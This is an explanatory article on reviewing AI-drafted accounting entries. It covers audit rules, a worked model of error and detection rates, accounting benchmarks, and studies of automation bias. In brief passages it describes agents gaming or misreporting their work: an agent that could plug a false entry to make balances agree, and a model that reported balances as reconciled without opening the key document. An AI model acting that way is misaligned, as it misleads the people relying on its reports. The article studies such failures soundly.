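The PCAOB updated its agendas in the week of 2 October, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking* (2026). Its staff is considering more specific guidance for auditors on "super intelligence", according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The agenda does not define this term, which seems to refer to AI in general. The guidance would cover both how a company's use of it in financial reporting affects the audit and how auditors use it themselves. The agenda gives no publication date. It also lists a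 research project on how auditors and companies use new technology, the only project kept from the previous leadership's 2025 agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

Some who wrote to the board this year want it to examine reviews more closely. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, named management review among the areas with "persistent evidence of audit challenges", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The audit firm RSM asked inspectors to focus on whether auditors used sound judgment rather than on "documentation formalities". The two requests are compatible because auditors can test reviews better without keeping longer records.

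Many countries outside the United States use auditing standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The board has proposed revising three of them: ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, which compare figures with what the auditor would expect. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026), the proposals include a new definition of audit evidence suited to digital records and stronger requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The stronger requirements would presumably apply to an AI-prepared reconciliation, like any other information from the company, so auditors would have to do more before relying on one.

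### Rules for the auditor's own AI

The PCAOB's leaders have talked mostly about auditors' use of AI. In December 2025 George Botic, then acting chair, warned that relying on it too much could "erode qualities that go to the core" of being an effective auditor, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). His successor, Demetrios Logothetis, sounds less worried. He calls auditing part science and part art, and thinks AI may automate the science while the art "is always going to come down to people", according to CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be “a black box,” chair says* (2026), published in June. Neither statement helps an auditor decide how much evidence to demand from a client whose controller reviews an AI agent's work.

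The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance works through a hypothetical AI tool and explains how firms might document such tools. It covers the auditor's technology, not the client's, and adds no new requirements.

| Standard, proposal or guidance | Company's AI | Auditor's own AI | Status in early December 2026 |
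|---|---|---|---|
| AS 2201 | Applies to controls that use AI, without special rules for them | Not its subject | In force |
| Amendments to AS 1105 and AS 2301 | Reliability of electronic information from the company | Following up items that analysis software identifies | In effect for years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| PCAOB staff guidance | Effect on the audit | Use in the audit | Under consideration, no date |
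| Proposed ISA 330, 500 and 520 | General requirements for evidence | General requirements for evidence | Open for comment until 15 December |
| FRC guidance | Not its subject | Use and documentation of AI tools | Published June 2025 |

CalCPA's article warns auditors of private companies that an AI-generated exception report or a "green-lit dashboard" is not sufficient appropriate evidence on its own. It also reports that PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms for using AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the tool or dealt with false alarms. The article does not name the inspection reports, so it is hard to know how often this has happened.

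If auditors use AI themselves, they could eventually rely less on controls and more on direct testing. According to the PCAOB's 2024 release, auditors already sometimes analyse every transaction in an account instead of a sample. If software could reliably compare all the manufacturer's customer invoices with delivery records and later payments, there would be no risk of picking an unrepresentative sample, and the auditor would have much less reason to rely on the controller's review to avoid testing 60 items.

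If the auditor's AI and the company's AI use the same underlying model, both may misread the same delivery record. The auditor's software may also flag more items than the audit team can easily investigate, but under the amended AS 2301 the team still has to determine whether they point to misstatements or control deficiencies. When the software finds a wrong invoice that the controller approved, the error is evidence about her review as well as about the balance.

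## What an approval shows about correctness

An auditor who tests fewer invoices because a controller reviewed them is assuming that the invoices are probably right because a competent person approved them. A chief financial officer who certifies accounts that other people checked makes the same assumption. This reasoning works only if the person who approved an entry would have stopped it if it had been wrong.

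### From "approved" to "right"

Suppose the AI agent again drafts an electricity accrual for $4,000 when the cost was $40,000. For Reed's review to fix this, the material she is given has to show the error, and she has to look at it, recognise the error and act on it. The corrected entry then has to reach the ledger.

If Reed sees only the agent's summary, she cannot tell that the agent misread the meter worksheet. Attaching the worksheet lets her see that mistake, but not a mistake in the worksheet itself. If a meter is faulty, every document she can open may show the same wrong figure.

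An attached worksheet doesn't help if Reed approves 600 entries with one click. Even if she reads it, she may miss errors that take knowledge to recognise, so her competence matters most at this step. Suppose the company spends $60,000 on a new factory roof and the agent records the cost as a repair. Reed can see the invoice, but she will object only if she knows that a new roof is an asset, whose cost the company should spread over the years it expects to use it.

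Reed may also recognise an error and approve the entry anyway, for example if it is nine in the evening on the last day of the close, the entry is wrong by $1,800, and fixing it would mean reopening a subledger. Even if she sends the entry back, the correction can introduce another error. If Chen enters $40,000 as a new accrual and nobody deletes the agent's draft, the ledger will show $44,000.

The first three steps determine the detection rate, the share of wrong entries the reviewer finds. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, Reed finds 0.9³, or 73%, of the errors. If the last two steps are equally reliable, only 59% of the errors are corrected in the ledger. One weak step can ruin the review. If only 10% of errors are visible in what Reed sees, she can't find more than 10% of them, however expert and careful she is.

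### How many errors remain

We call the error rate *e* and the detection rate *d*. We assume for now that every error Reed finds gets corrected and that she never changes a correct entry.

Suppose the agent drafts 4,000 entries in a quarter, with *e* = 2% and *d* = 60%. Then 80 entries are wrong, and Reed corrects 48 of them. She approves the other 3,952 entries unchanged, and 32 of those, or 0.81%, are wrong. In general, that share is *e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*).

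Under the formula, the chance that an entry is wrong falls from 2% before review to 0.81% after Reed approves it unchanged. If she approves everything unread, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 2%. Her approvals then add no evidence that the entries are right, even though 98% of them are.

The difficulty is that the company normally knows neither *e* nor *d*. It knows the correction rate, which here is 48 out of 4,000, or 1.2%. Under these assumptions, the correction rate equals *e* times *d*, and many different pairs of numbers multiply to 1.2%:

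| Error rate before review | Detection rate | Wrong entries | Corrected | Left in the ledger | Share of unchanged approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 60% | 80 | 48 | 32 | 0.81% |
| 4% | 30% | 160 | 48 | 112 | 2.8% |
| 12% | 10% | 480 | 48 | 432 | 10.9% |

A perfect reviewer could make the same number of corrections to a good agent's drafts as a poor reviewer who misses most of a bad agent's errors. The company can therefore conclude that at least 1.2% of the drafts were wrong, but it can't use the count to put a useful upper limit on the error rate.

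A change in the correction rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose it falls from 1.2% to 0.6% the next quarter. If the agent's error rate has halved to 1%, 16 errors remain. If the agent is no better but Reed's detection rate has halved to 30%, 56 remain. A manager who sees only the correction rate might conclude in both cases that the agent has improved.

Real reviewers also raise false alarms, which makes the correction rate even harder to interpret. Suppose Reed changes 0.5% of the correct entries, or about 20. Then only 28 of her 48 changes fixed real errors, and her detection rate was 35%, not 60%. If the other 20 changes all introduced errors, the ledger now contains 52 old errors and 20 new ones, only 8 fewer in total than the 80 she started with.

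To resolve this ambiguity, a company needs a second measurement that doesn't depend on what Reed noticed, such as the result of reperforming a random sample of the entries she approved.

### When the AI improves

Suppose the vendor replaces the model and the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. Reed now encounters few errors, and her detection rate falls from 70% to 30%. With the old model, 200 of 4,000 entries were wrong and she found 140, which left 60 errors, or 1.5% of all entries. With the new model, 20 are wrong and she finds 6, which leaves 14, or 0.35%.

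The accounts now contain less than a quarter as many errors, although Reed has become much worse at finding them. But her review now contributes little to their accuracy. If she spends two minutes on each entry, the quarter's reviews take 133 hours with either model. She used to find an error every 57 minutes on average, and now she finds one about every 22 hours.

Reed's detection rate could fall even if she works as carefully as ever, because a better model may eliminate the easy errors first. Suppose an old agent made 80 errors. Of these, 50 were visible on the approval screen, and Reed caught 48 of them. Finding the other 30 required reading a contract, and she caught none, so her detection rate was 60%. If a new agent makes only 10 visible errors but still makes the other 30, she will catch about 10 out of 40, or roughly 25%.

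There is some evidence that AI errors are shifting from ones a reviewer can often spot, such as a broken formula, to ones that may leave a spreadsheet looking perfect, such as a misread contract. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the attempts with wrong final calculations went wrong because of misreadings or poor professional judgment, and 13% because of errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Among eight agents from other developers, which failed more often, the figures were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer building errors, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

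An auditor could reasonably call Reed's new review a weaker control, even though the accounts are more accurate. The weakness would matter if a later update made the agent worse. If the error rate returned to 5% and Reed still found only 30% of errors, 140 would remain, more than twice as many as before the first upgrade.

### Counting errors and measuring money

All of these figures count errors, so they give a $200 mistake the same weight as a $900,000 one. Suppose that 79 of the 80 wrong entries are off by $200 each and one is off by $900,000. If Reed catches 48 of the small ones, she has found 60% of the errors but only about 1% of the misstated dollars. If she catches only the large one, she has found 1.25% of the errors but 98% of the dollars. The second review is much more useful to investors, though it looks much worse when measured by the number of corrections.

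*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) similarly criticises AI tests for seldom measuring how prone a model is to rare, catastrophic errors, even though deleting a company's live database does far more harm than misspelling a command.

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, tried to measure the cost of errors in money. They generated accounts and tax filings for invented Brazilian companies, inserted errors, and asked AI agents to find them, so the agents were checking the records rather than preparing them. They priced a missed error at the expected tax penalty and a false alarm at 250 Brazilian reais of a professional's time.

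In one comparison, adding an AI agent to a strong set of fixed rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 more false alarms. The combination cost more than the rules alone in 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed, yet it was R$679 cheaper on average because a few of its findings were worth a lot. That saving was uncertain and would disappear if a false alarm cost more than about R$581. Theodoro and Theodoro treat the result as exploratory because one of the study's checks failed, but it still shows that a count of companies and an average in money can favour different choices.

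Totals can mislead too, because even large errors can cancel out if they are in opposite directions. For *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, a post on a bookkeeping product's blog, Kurkiewicz (2026) had an AI model enter 59 transactions for a small British company's sales tax return. The net tax was within 7 pence of the figure that two people had prepared and checked. Kurkiewicz also scored six details of every transaction, which can reveal errors that don't show in the net figure.

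### What tests show about AI's error rate

The main public evidence on *e* comes from tests, many of them published by companies with something to sell.

The best-known early test is AccountingBench, which Penrose Labs published in 2025. AI models had to close the books for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using a year of its financial data, with a certified public accountant's work as the baseline. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but the gap grew over the year to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

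The models sometimes miscategorized transactions or recorded them before working out what the source data meant. They had difficulty correcting these mistakes and eventually stopped trying, which led to more errors. A reviewer who checked only the first month would have had little warning of this.

Those models are now well out of date, so the 15% is not a guide to current systems. But errors can still build up in the same way. The 32 errors left after Reed's review affect the next quarter's opening balances, and the agent may use the incorrect entries as examples when it records similar costs. An agent told to make two balances agree could also add a false entry for the exact difference, and a reviewer who only checks that the balances agree would approve it.

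Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 got 16.58% of accounting reasoning problems right. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is very weak evidence of how well the models a company could buy in 2026 would perform.

DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, has tested newer models on tasks such as classifying transactions, reconciling bank accounts and closing the month. Abaza (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, reported the August results for 42 models on 101 tasks, with no partial credit. Grok 4.5 came first with 84.2%, followed by GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 with 83.2% each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% but the later Opus 5 scored only 72.3%, so a company shouldn't assume that its vendor's latest update has reduced *e*.

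DualEntry's scores are hard to compare over time. GPT-4 scored 19.8% in DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* but 39.8% in results that Woosung Chun, the company's chief financial officer, published in the spring. A model that old is unlikely to have doubled its ability, so the test probably changed. Chun found that models that understood accounting concepts often did badly at bank reconciliation and month-end close. He recommends using AI inside a system with validation and audit trails. DualEntry sells accounting software, so it could benefit from this advice.

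*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test from Mercor, which sells data and expert work to AI developers, and Ramp, a finance software company with its own accounting agent. The test has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at month-end. The models had to find the relevant files themselves, and experts wrote an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria for grading each task.

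In July, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 61.8% by late September. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports a top score of 71.5% by late November, but part of the rise may be because the test had shrunk to 100 tasks. Even the best models still fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

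The models were also inconsistent in the July results. Each model attempted every task eight times. At best, a model got 21.5% of tasks entirely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% entirely right all eight times. If an agent handles a difficult reconciliation perfectly in March, Reed can't assume it will do so again in April.

These scores probably exaggerate how often AI gets ordinary work wrong, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had done badly. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports an easier test from Mercor, in which 12 licensed CPAs with an average of about five and a half years' experience attempted simplified versions of four month-end tasks. The CPAs scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

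The accountants worked without colleagues or any knowledge of the company, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. Barton also notes that the tasks favour what AI does best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions. But the comparison still shows that human preparers make mistakes too. A company that replaces them with AI may reduce *e*, even if the AI is far from perfect.

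Opus 5 took all three of these tests:

| Test | Tasks | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Barton, October 2026 | Four simplified month-end tasks | 100% |
| Abaza, August 2026 | 101 accounting tasks, each right or wrong | 72.3% of tasks |
| Mercor, late September 2026 | Long month-end tasks chosen for difficulty | 54.5% of grading criteria |

Subtracting these scores from 100% gives an *e* of 0%, 27.7% or 45.5% for the same model. None of these is the error rate for the manufacturer's 4,000 entries, most of which may be routine. Newer models have come out since, but their scores on other kinds of financial work don't show how often they would get these entries wrong. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent* with 69.47% on 19 November, but that test covers research by financial analysts, not preparing accounts. The manufacturer will have to measure *e* on its own entries,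 and again when the model changes.

### Errors that look right

The tests are more informative about the kinds of errors to expect. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models in their July test. None involved misusing a tool, and between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were errors of reasoning. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then used the wrong basis for the final answer. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a report by a charity's programme director as written permission from the donor, and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed this error.

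In another example, a law firm paid some costs on its clients' behalf. It had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an expense, but should have recorded them as an asset because it could recover the money. The model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the detailed ledger of such advances with the general ledger and look for costs in the wrong category. Both balances were zero, so the model reported that they agreed and that the general ledger needed no adjustment. It had never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees.

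The two balances agreed because the fees were missing from both. If Reed's procedure required her only to confirm that the balances matched, she could follow it perfectly and approve the same mistake. To find the mistake, she would have to open a document that the model had not used and that its answer gave her no reason to look for.

### Entries that nobody drafted

Approvals also provide no evidence about entries that the agent never drafted, as in the Vanishing Accrual case that Emett and colleagues describe. Suppose a supplier who charges $30,000 a month switches to quarterly bills in April, and the agent stops recording the cost. Reed could find every error in the 4,000 entries in her queue, and April expenses would still be $30,000 too low. The missing entry does not affect *e* or *d*, because both are calculated from the entries in the queue.

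If April's variance analysis doesn't reveal the omission, it will be harder to find in May, because comparing May with April would show no cost in either month. A comparison with the budget or with the previous May might still reveal it. If nobody notices, by the end of June the company will owe $90,000 that does not appear in its books.

Reed's approval could support completeness if she compared the queue with something other than the agent's output, such as a list of suppliers with current contracts. She would then see that a supplier that charges $30,000 a month has no entry for April. The record should state that she made this comparison, since 4,000 approvals of individual entries do not show that she did.

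### Estimates

Some estimates have no single right answer. Suppose the agent estimates that customers will fail to pay $1.2 million of the $50 million they owe. Anything from $0.9 million to $1.5 million might be reasonable, depending on what one expects of the economy. Two competent reviewers could approve figures $600,000 apart without either making a mistake.

Approving such a figure can mean only that the method, data and assumptions were reasonable given what the company knew at the time. Some of these can still be factually right or wrong. Emett and colleagues describe a finance team whose AI forecast cash flows using outdated payment terms from an old customer contract. A reviewer could have found that error by opening the current contract. But a reviewer has to judge whether a recession will push more customers into default, because there is no document to check that against.

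Tests of AI accounting mostly leave out such questions. *FinBalance* (2026), a test of reconciliation work, fixes the accounting policies and tax assumptions so that each problem has one answer, and leaves out judgments about materiality. Benchek and colleagues also required every task to have a single defensible answer. Even so, nearly every model did worst on schedules and accruals, which they describe as requiring a lot of judgment. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria there and 59.4% for reconciliations. An agent's accuracy at matching invoices is therefore weak evidence that its estimates are sound.

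The eventual outcome is only a rough guide to whether a single estimate was reasonable. If customers fail to pay $1.6 million, the $1.2 million estimate may still have been reasonable, because a large customer could have gone bankrupt without warning. It would be different if Reed had known that this customer was already paying late. Emett and colleagues suggest documenting contrary information and disagreements between reviewers, which would let a tester see what Reed knew when she approved the figure.

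A series of estimates is more informative. Emett and colleagues recommend regularly comparing forecasts with actual results, and one measure they list is the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. Suppose the agent's estimates of unpaid debts are 10% too low in each of four quarters. The measure is 10%, the same as if two estimates were 10% too high and two were 10% too low. But estimates that are always too low make profit look too high every quarter, so the company should track the direction of the errors as well as their size. Each of the four estimates may have been within the reasonable range when Reed approved it, and she could have noticed the bias only by looking at them together.

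## How well people find errors in AI-prepared work

Before relying on Reed's review, the manufacturer would benefit from knowing how many errors a competent and honest reviewer usually finds. Researchers have studied this for decades with spreadsheets, X-rays and luggage scans, and more recently with documents said to be drafted by AI. People in these experiments often found closer to half of the errors than all of them, and the share depended heavily on the kind of error and the review conditions.

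### Why a reviewer misses an error

Suppose the meter worksheet is one click away and Reed still approves $4,000 for electricity that cost $40,000. She may have shown automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as Reed would by accepting the $4,000. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as Reed would if she checked the ten entries the agent marked as unusual and overlooked a mistake in an eleventh.

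Automation bias is only one possible cause. She may have become less vigilant after three hours of similar entries. She may have seen so few errors lately that she no longer expected one. She may have anchored on the draft, which means starting from the agent's figure and adjusting it too little, for instance by raising $4,000 to $25,000. Or she may have lacked the time to open the worksheet or the knowledge to understand it.

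These causes call for different remedies, since a later deadline won't help someone who doesn't know that a new roof is an asset. They also leave different traces, even in a full record of review:

| Cause | Likely trace in the record |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | An unopened worksheet, but no trace if she opened it and trusted the agent anyway |
| Missing what the AI did not flag | Questions and opened files only for flagged entries |
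| Declining vigilance | Fewer questions and shorter reviews late in a session |
| Rarity of errors | Fewer corrections over several months, which a better agent would also produce |
| Anchoring | A correction that goes only part of the way, which a tester can recognise by recalculating the amount |
| Lack of time | Approvals a few seconds apart |
| Lack of knowledge | Usually none, because she may open every document and ask nothing |

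Most of these traces also have an innocent explanation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI agents, found that no single behaviour consistently marked good or poor oversight. Some participants had deliberately chosen not to check low-priority work, which may be sensible. Others had checked less without noticing at the time, which is another reason not to rely on a reviewer's own account of how carefully she worked.

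*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that automation bias is hard to prove because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have concluded. The electricity accrual is easier to judge because a tester can recalculate the right answer, but that shows only that Reed was wrong. To find out why, the company would have to compare many of her reviews, such as those from the first and last hours of a session.

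### Choi and Xie's study of accountants

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT ran the best-known field study of accountants working with generative AI. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies. Nine of the accountants worked for a firm that partnered with the researchers, and nearly all the others used that firm's software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post that quotes the paper at length. About 10% of those surveyed used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

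Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and on quality assurance. They also closed the books 7.5 days sooner. According to the blog post, this is a 35% reduction, from an average of 21.6 days to 14.1.

The ledgers of companies using AI were also 12% more granular, meaning that accountants sorted transactions into more separate accounts. Choi and Xie treat this as a sign of better reporting. Finer sorting can make reports more informative, but a ledger is just as granular when an accountant wrongly puts a client dinner under "bonuses" instead of "meals".

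Experienced accountants tended to step in when the AI's confidence scores were low. Less experienced ones "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low" (the paper, quoted in CFO Dive) or may make too little use of its suggestions, and they gained less from the software either way. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, makes the stronger claim that junior staff were more likely to take outputs at face value even when the system flagged them as uncertain.

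Experience also affected what people used AI for. An accountant with one standard deviation more experience used it 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. This looks like good judgment, since a wrong category is usually easier to see than a wrong estimate. In the survey, 62% of the accountants were concerned about mistakes by AI, but MIT Sloan reports that they still tended to follow its suggestions for uncertain transactions.

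None of these findings gives a detection rate. The field data show whether an accountant accepted or changed a suggestion, but measuring how many errors the accountant missed would require the right answer for each transaction from an independent source. A senior accountant who overrides the AI may be replacing a correct category with a wrong one. Stepping in when confidence is low also doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. In the full record of Reed's review, the agent gave its $4,000 draft a confidence of 94%, so a senior accountant guided by the score would have had no reason to check that draft.

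The firms chose for themselves whether to use AI, which also weakens the comparison between users and non-users. Choi and Xie acknowledge this in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), their entry in a public registry of experiments. Well-run firms may both adopt new software sooner and close their books faster, in which case AI does not explain the whole 7.5 days.

To get around this, they planned to recruit about 300 accountants for an experiment that would randomly assign AI to some of them. The registry still listed the study as incomplete in April 2025. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised accounts faster and more accurately than those without. This is good evidence that people do the task better with the software, but a participant who accepted every suggestion from an accurate system would also have beaten the control group, so the pilot doesn't show how well participants reviewed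 the AI's work. Murray reports that the study offers early evidence that AI errors may pass through human review.

### How many errors people find

In a more direct test in January 2026, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues gave managers in finance and human resources five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, 2026). The finance managers checked budgets. According to the experiment's registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the team recruited only people with at least two years of professional experience who prepared or reviewed such documents at least quarterly.

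In a study by Wiles and colleagues, managers who were told that an AI tool had drafted the documents found about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of the items they flagged were errors. Of the 813 managers in the final analysis, 100 submitted no reviewed documents.

Other managers were told that the same drafts came from either a human employee called Alex or an "AI employee" called ALEX-3. On average the label made no significant difference, and managers missed most of the errors whatever the label. This is evidence against the idea that people check AI's work much less carefully than a colleague's, at least when they have the same short time for both.

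The label did matter for managers whose own companies list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. Their combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 16% lower when the drafter was called an AI employee instead of an AI tool. They also assigned themselves less of the responsibility and were more likely to ask for another reviewer. Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that they were "just kind of kicking it down the road". The effect appeared in this subgroup and not overall, so it deserves some caution. Even so, a company loses nothing by calling its agent a tool and naming the person responsible for its work.

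Real reviewers might do better or worse than 41%. Reed knows her company's usual costs, whereas the managers reviewed an imaginary company's budgets. But every document in the experiment contained errors, while most entries in a real queue are right, which makes the wrong ones easier to miss.

The rate is in line with much older research without AI. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people found 60% of the errors on average in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives 50% to 60% for people inspecting spreadsheets alone, although they looked at every formula. The people who wrote the formulas got 95% to 98% of them right. Someone who prepares accruals well may therefore not be as good at finding errors in them.

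People are better at catching errors that look wrong by themselves. *Thinking is Bad* reports that proofreaders find 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". In accounts, an entry whose debits and credits differ is visibly wrong, like "ther", but to catch an accrual for $34,000 instead of $40,000, the reviewer has to know what the amount should have been.

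Leaving something out is also a common mistake. In two experiments described in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, omissions made up 31% and 53% of the errors people made when building spreadsheets. Checking every entry would not reveal these omissions, just as it would not reveal a missing accrual.

### When errors become rare

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The task is a little like comparing invoices with purchase orders, where nearly all pairs also match.

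In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a scanned bag. They wanted to know whether, when targets are rare, people become worse at telling them from other objects or more reluctant to report them. This distinction comes from signal detection theory.

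Suppose every entry looks suspicious to Reed to some degree. Correct entries score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, and both groups vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The distance of 2 is her sensitivity, or how well she can tell the groups apart. Her criterion is the score above which she objects. In a queue of 1,000 entries with 20 errors:

| Criterion | Share of errors missed | Errors missed | Correct entries questioned |
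|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | about 3 | about 156 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | about 22 |

Reed misses three times as many errors when she raises her criterion from 1 to 2, although she can distinguish errors from correct work just as well as before. Caruso and colleagues similarly found that when targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly.

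The table also shows that raising the criterion isn't simply careless, since it reduces Reed's wrong calls from 159 to 32 and leaves her colleagues far fewer unnecessary questions to answer at month-end. It is the wrong choice only if missing an error does much more harm than asking an unnecessary question, as it obviously does for a $900,000 entry.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). The effect was stronger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, because they kept learning that there was nothing to find. Reed seldom gets such feedback, so the effect may be weaker in a financial close. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broadened their definition of a target as targets became rarer.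 A reviewer who did this might start to query trivial rounding differences.

There are other reasons not to apply the numbers directly to accounting. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published mainly the striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Still, in most of the conditions with rare targets, the targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, a plausible error rate for an agent's routine entries.

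Better AI can also make people check less carefully. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for letters while a mock AI system drew boxes around the supposed targets. As the system became more accurate, participants got faster and made fewer mistakes overall, but they were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. Participants who realised they had a poor system searched thoroughly and caught more of its mistakes. If Reed's detection rate falls after an upgrade, she may only be responding reasonably to the improved accuracy she has seen.

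### Too much trust and too little

Confident wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. In 12 of the 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

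In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. To check the score, the teachers only had to count the right answers. The fair score was 8 if four were right and 2 if one was.

When the proposed score was 3 points too low, the teachers' own scores were still about 1.4 points from the fair score on average if the proposal supposedly came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if it supposedly came from AI. They corrected only about half of the error. This looks like anchoring, and a tester could find the same pattern in an estimate that a reviewer raised but not far enough.

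Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, although the simple averages differ by only about 14%. When the proposed score was too high, the label made no significant difference, perhaps because the teachers expected a machine to be strict. The teachers who deferred most were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, and a finance department might pick similar people to review its AI agent.

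Auditors sometimes have the opposite problem and trust AI-supported advice too little. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes two experiments, published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, on auditors who receive such advice from specialists. Auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their skills discounted the advice even when it was good. A reviewer who felt the same way would reject more of an agent's correct entries, and her high correction rate would look like careful review.

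*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to think that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four did not. Many of those that found it paid online workers to do tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the three other studies that did this found much weaker evidence of the bias. Accountants reviewing their own company's books are more like these experts than like the online workers.

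But experts in studies rarely face a month-end backlog, and experiments with accountants who review generative AI's work are still scarce. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether automating audit work makes auditors less motivated and their later judgments worse, but the paper contains only predictions and no results.

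### Twelve seconds per entry

Suppose the manufacturer gives its agent more of the close, and Reed now has 1,200 entries to approve in four hours. Four hours is 14,400 seconds, so she has 12 seconds for each. A real check of an accrual might take her 55:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Read the entry and the agent's explanation | 10 |
| Open the worksheet and find the right row | 15 |
| Compare the amount, date and account | 10 |
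| Multiply the usage by the price | 15 |
| Decide and click | 5 |

At this pace, 1,200 entries would take more than 18 hours. If Reed glances at most entries for five seconds each so that she can check the rest properly, she has time to check 168 and glance at 1,032. Suppose that 2% of the entries are wrong, that a proper check finds 80% of errors and that a glance finds 10%. If she picks the 168 at random, she will find about 5 of the 24 errors.

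She will do much better in dollar terms if she picks the largest and riskiest entries. That is a reasonable way to review, and the company could make it official policy, as long as the record shows which 168 entries she actually checked.

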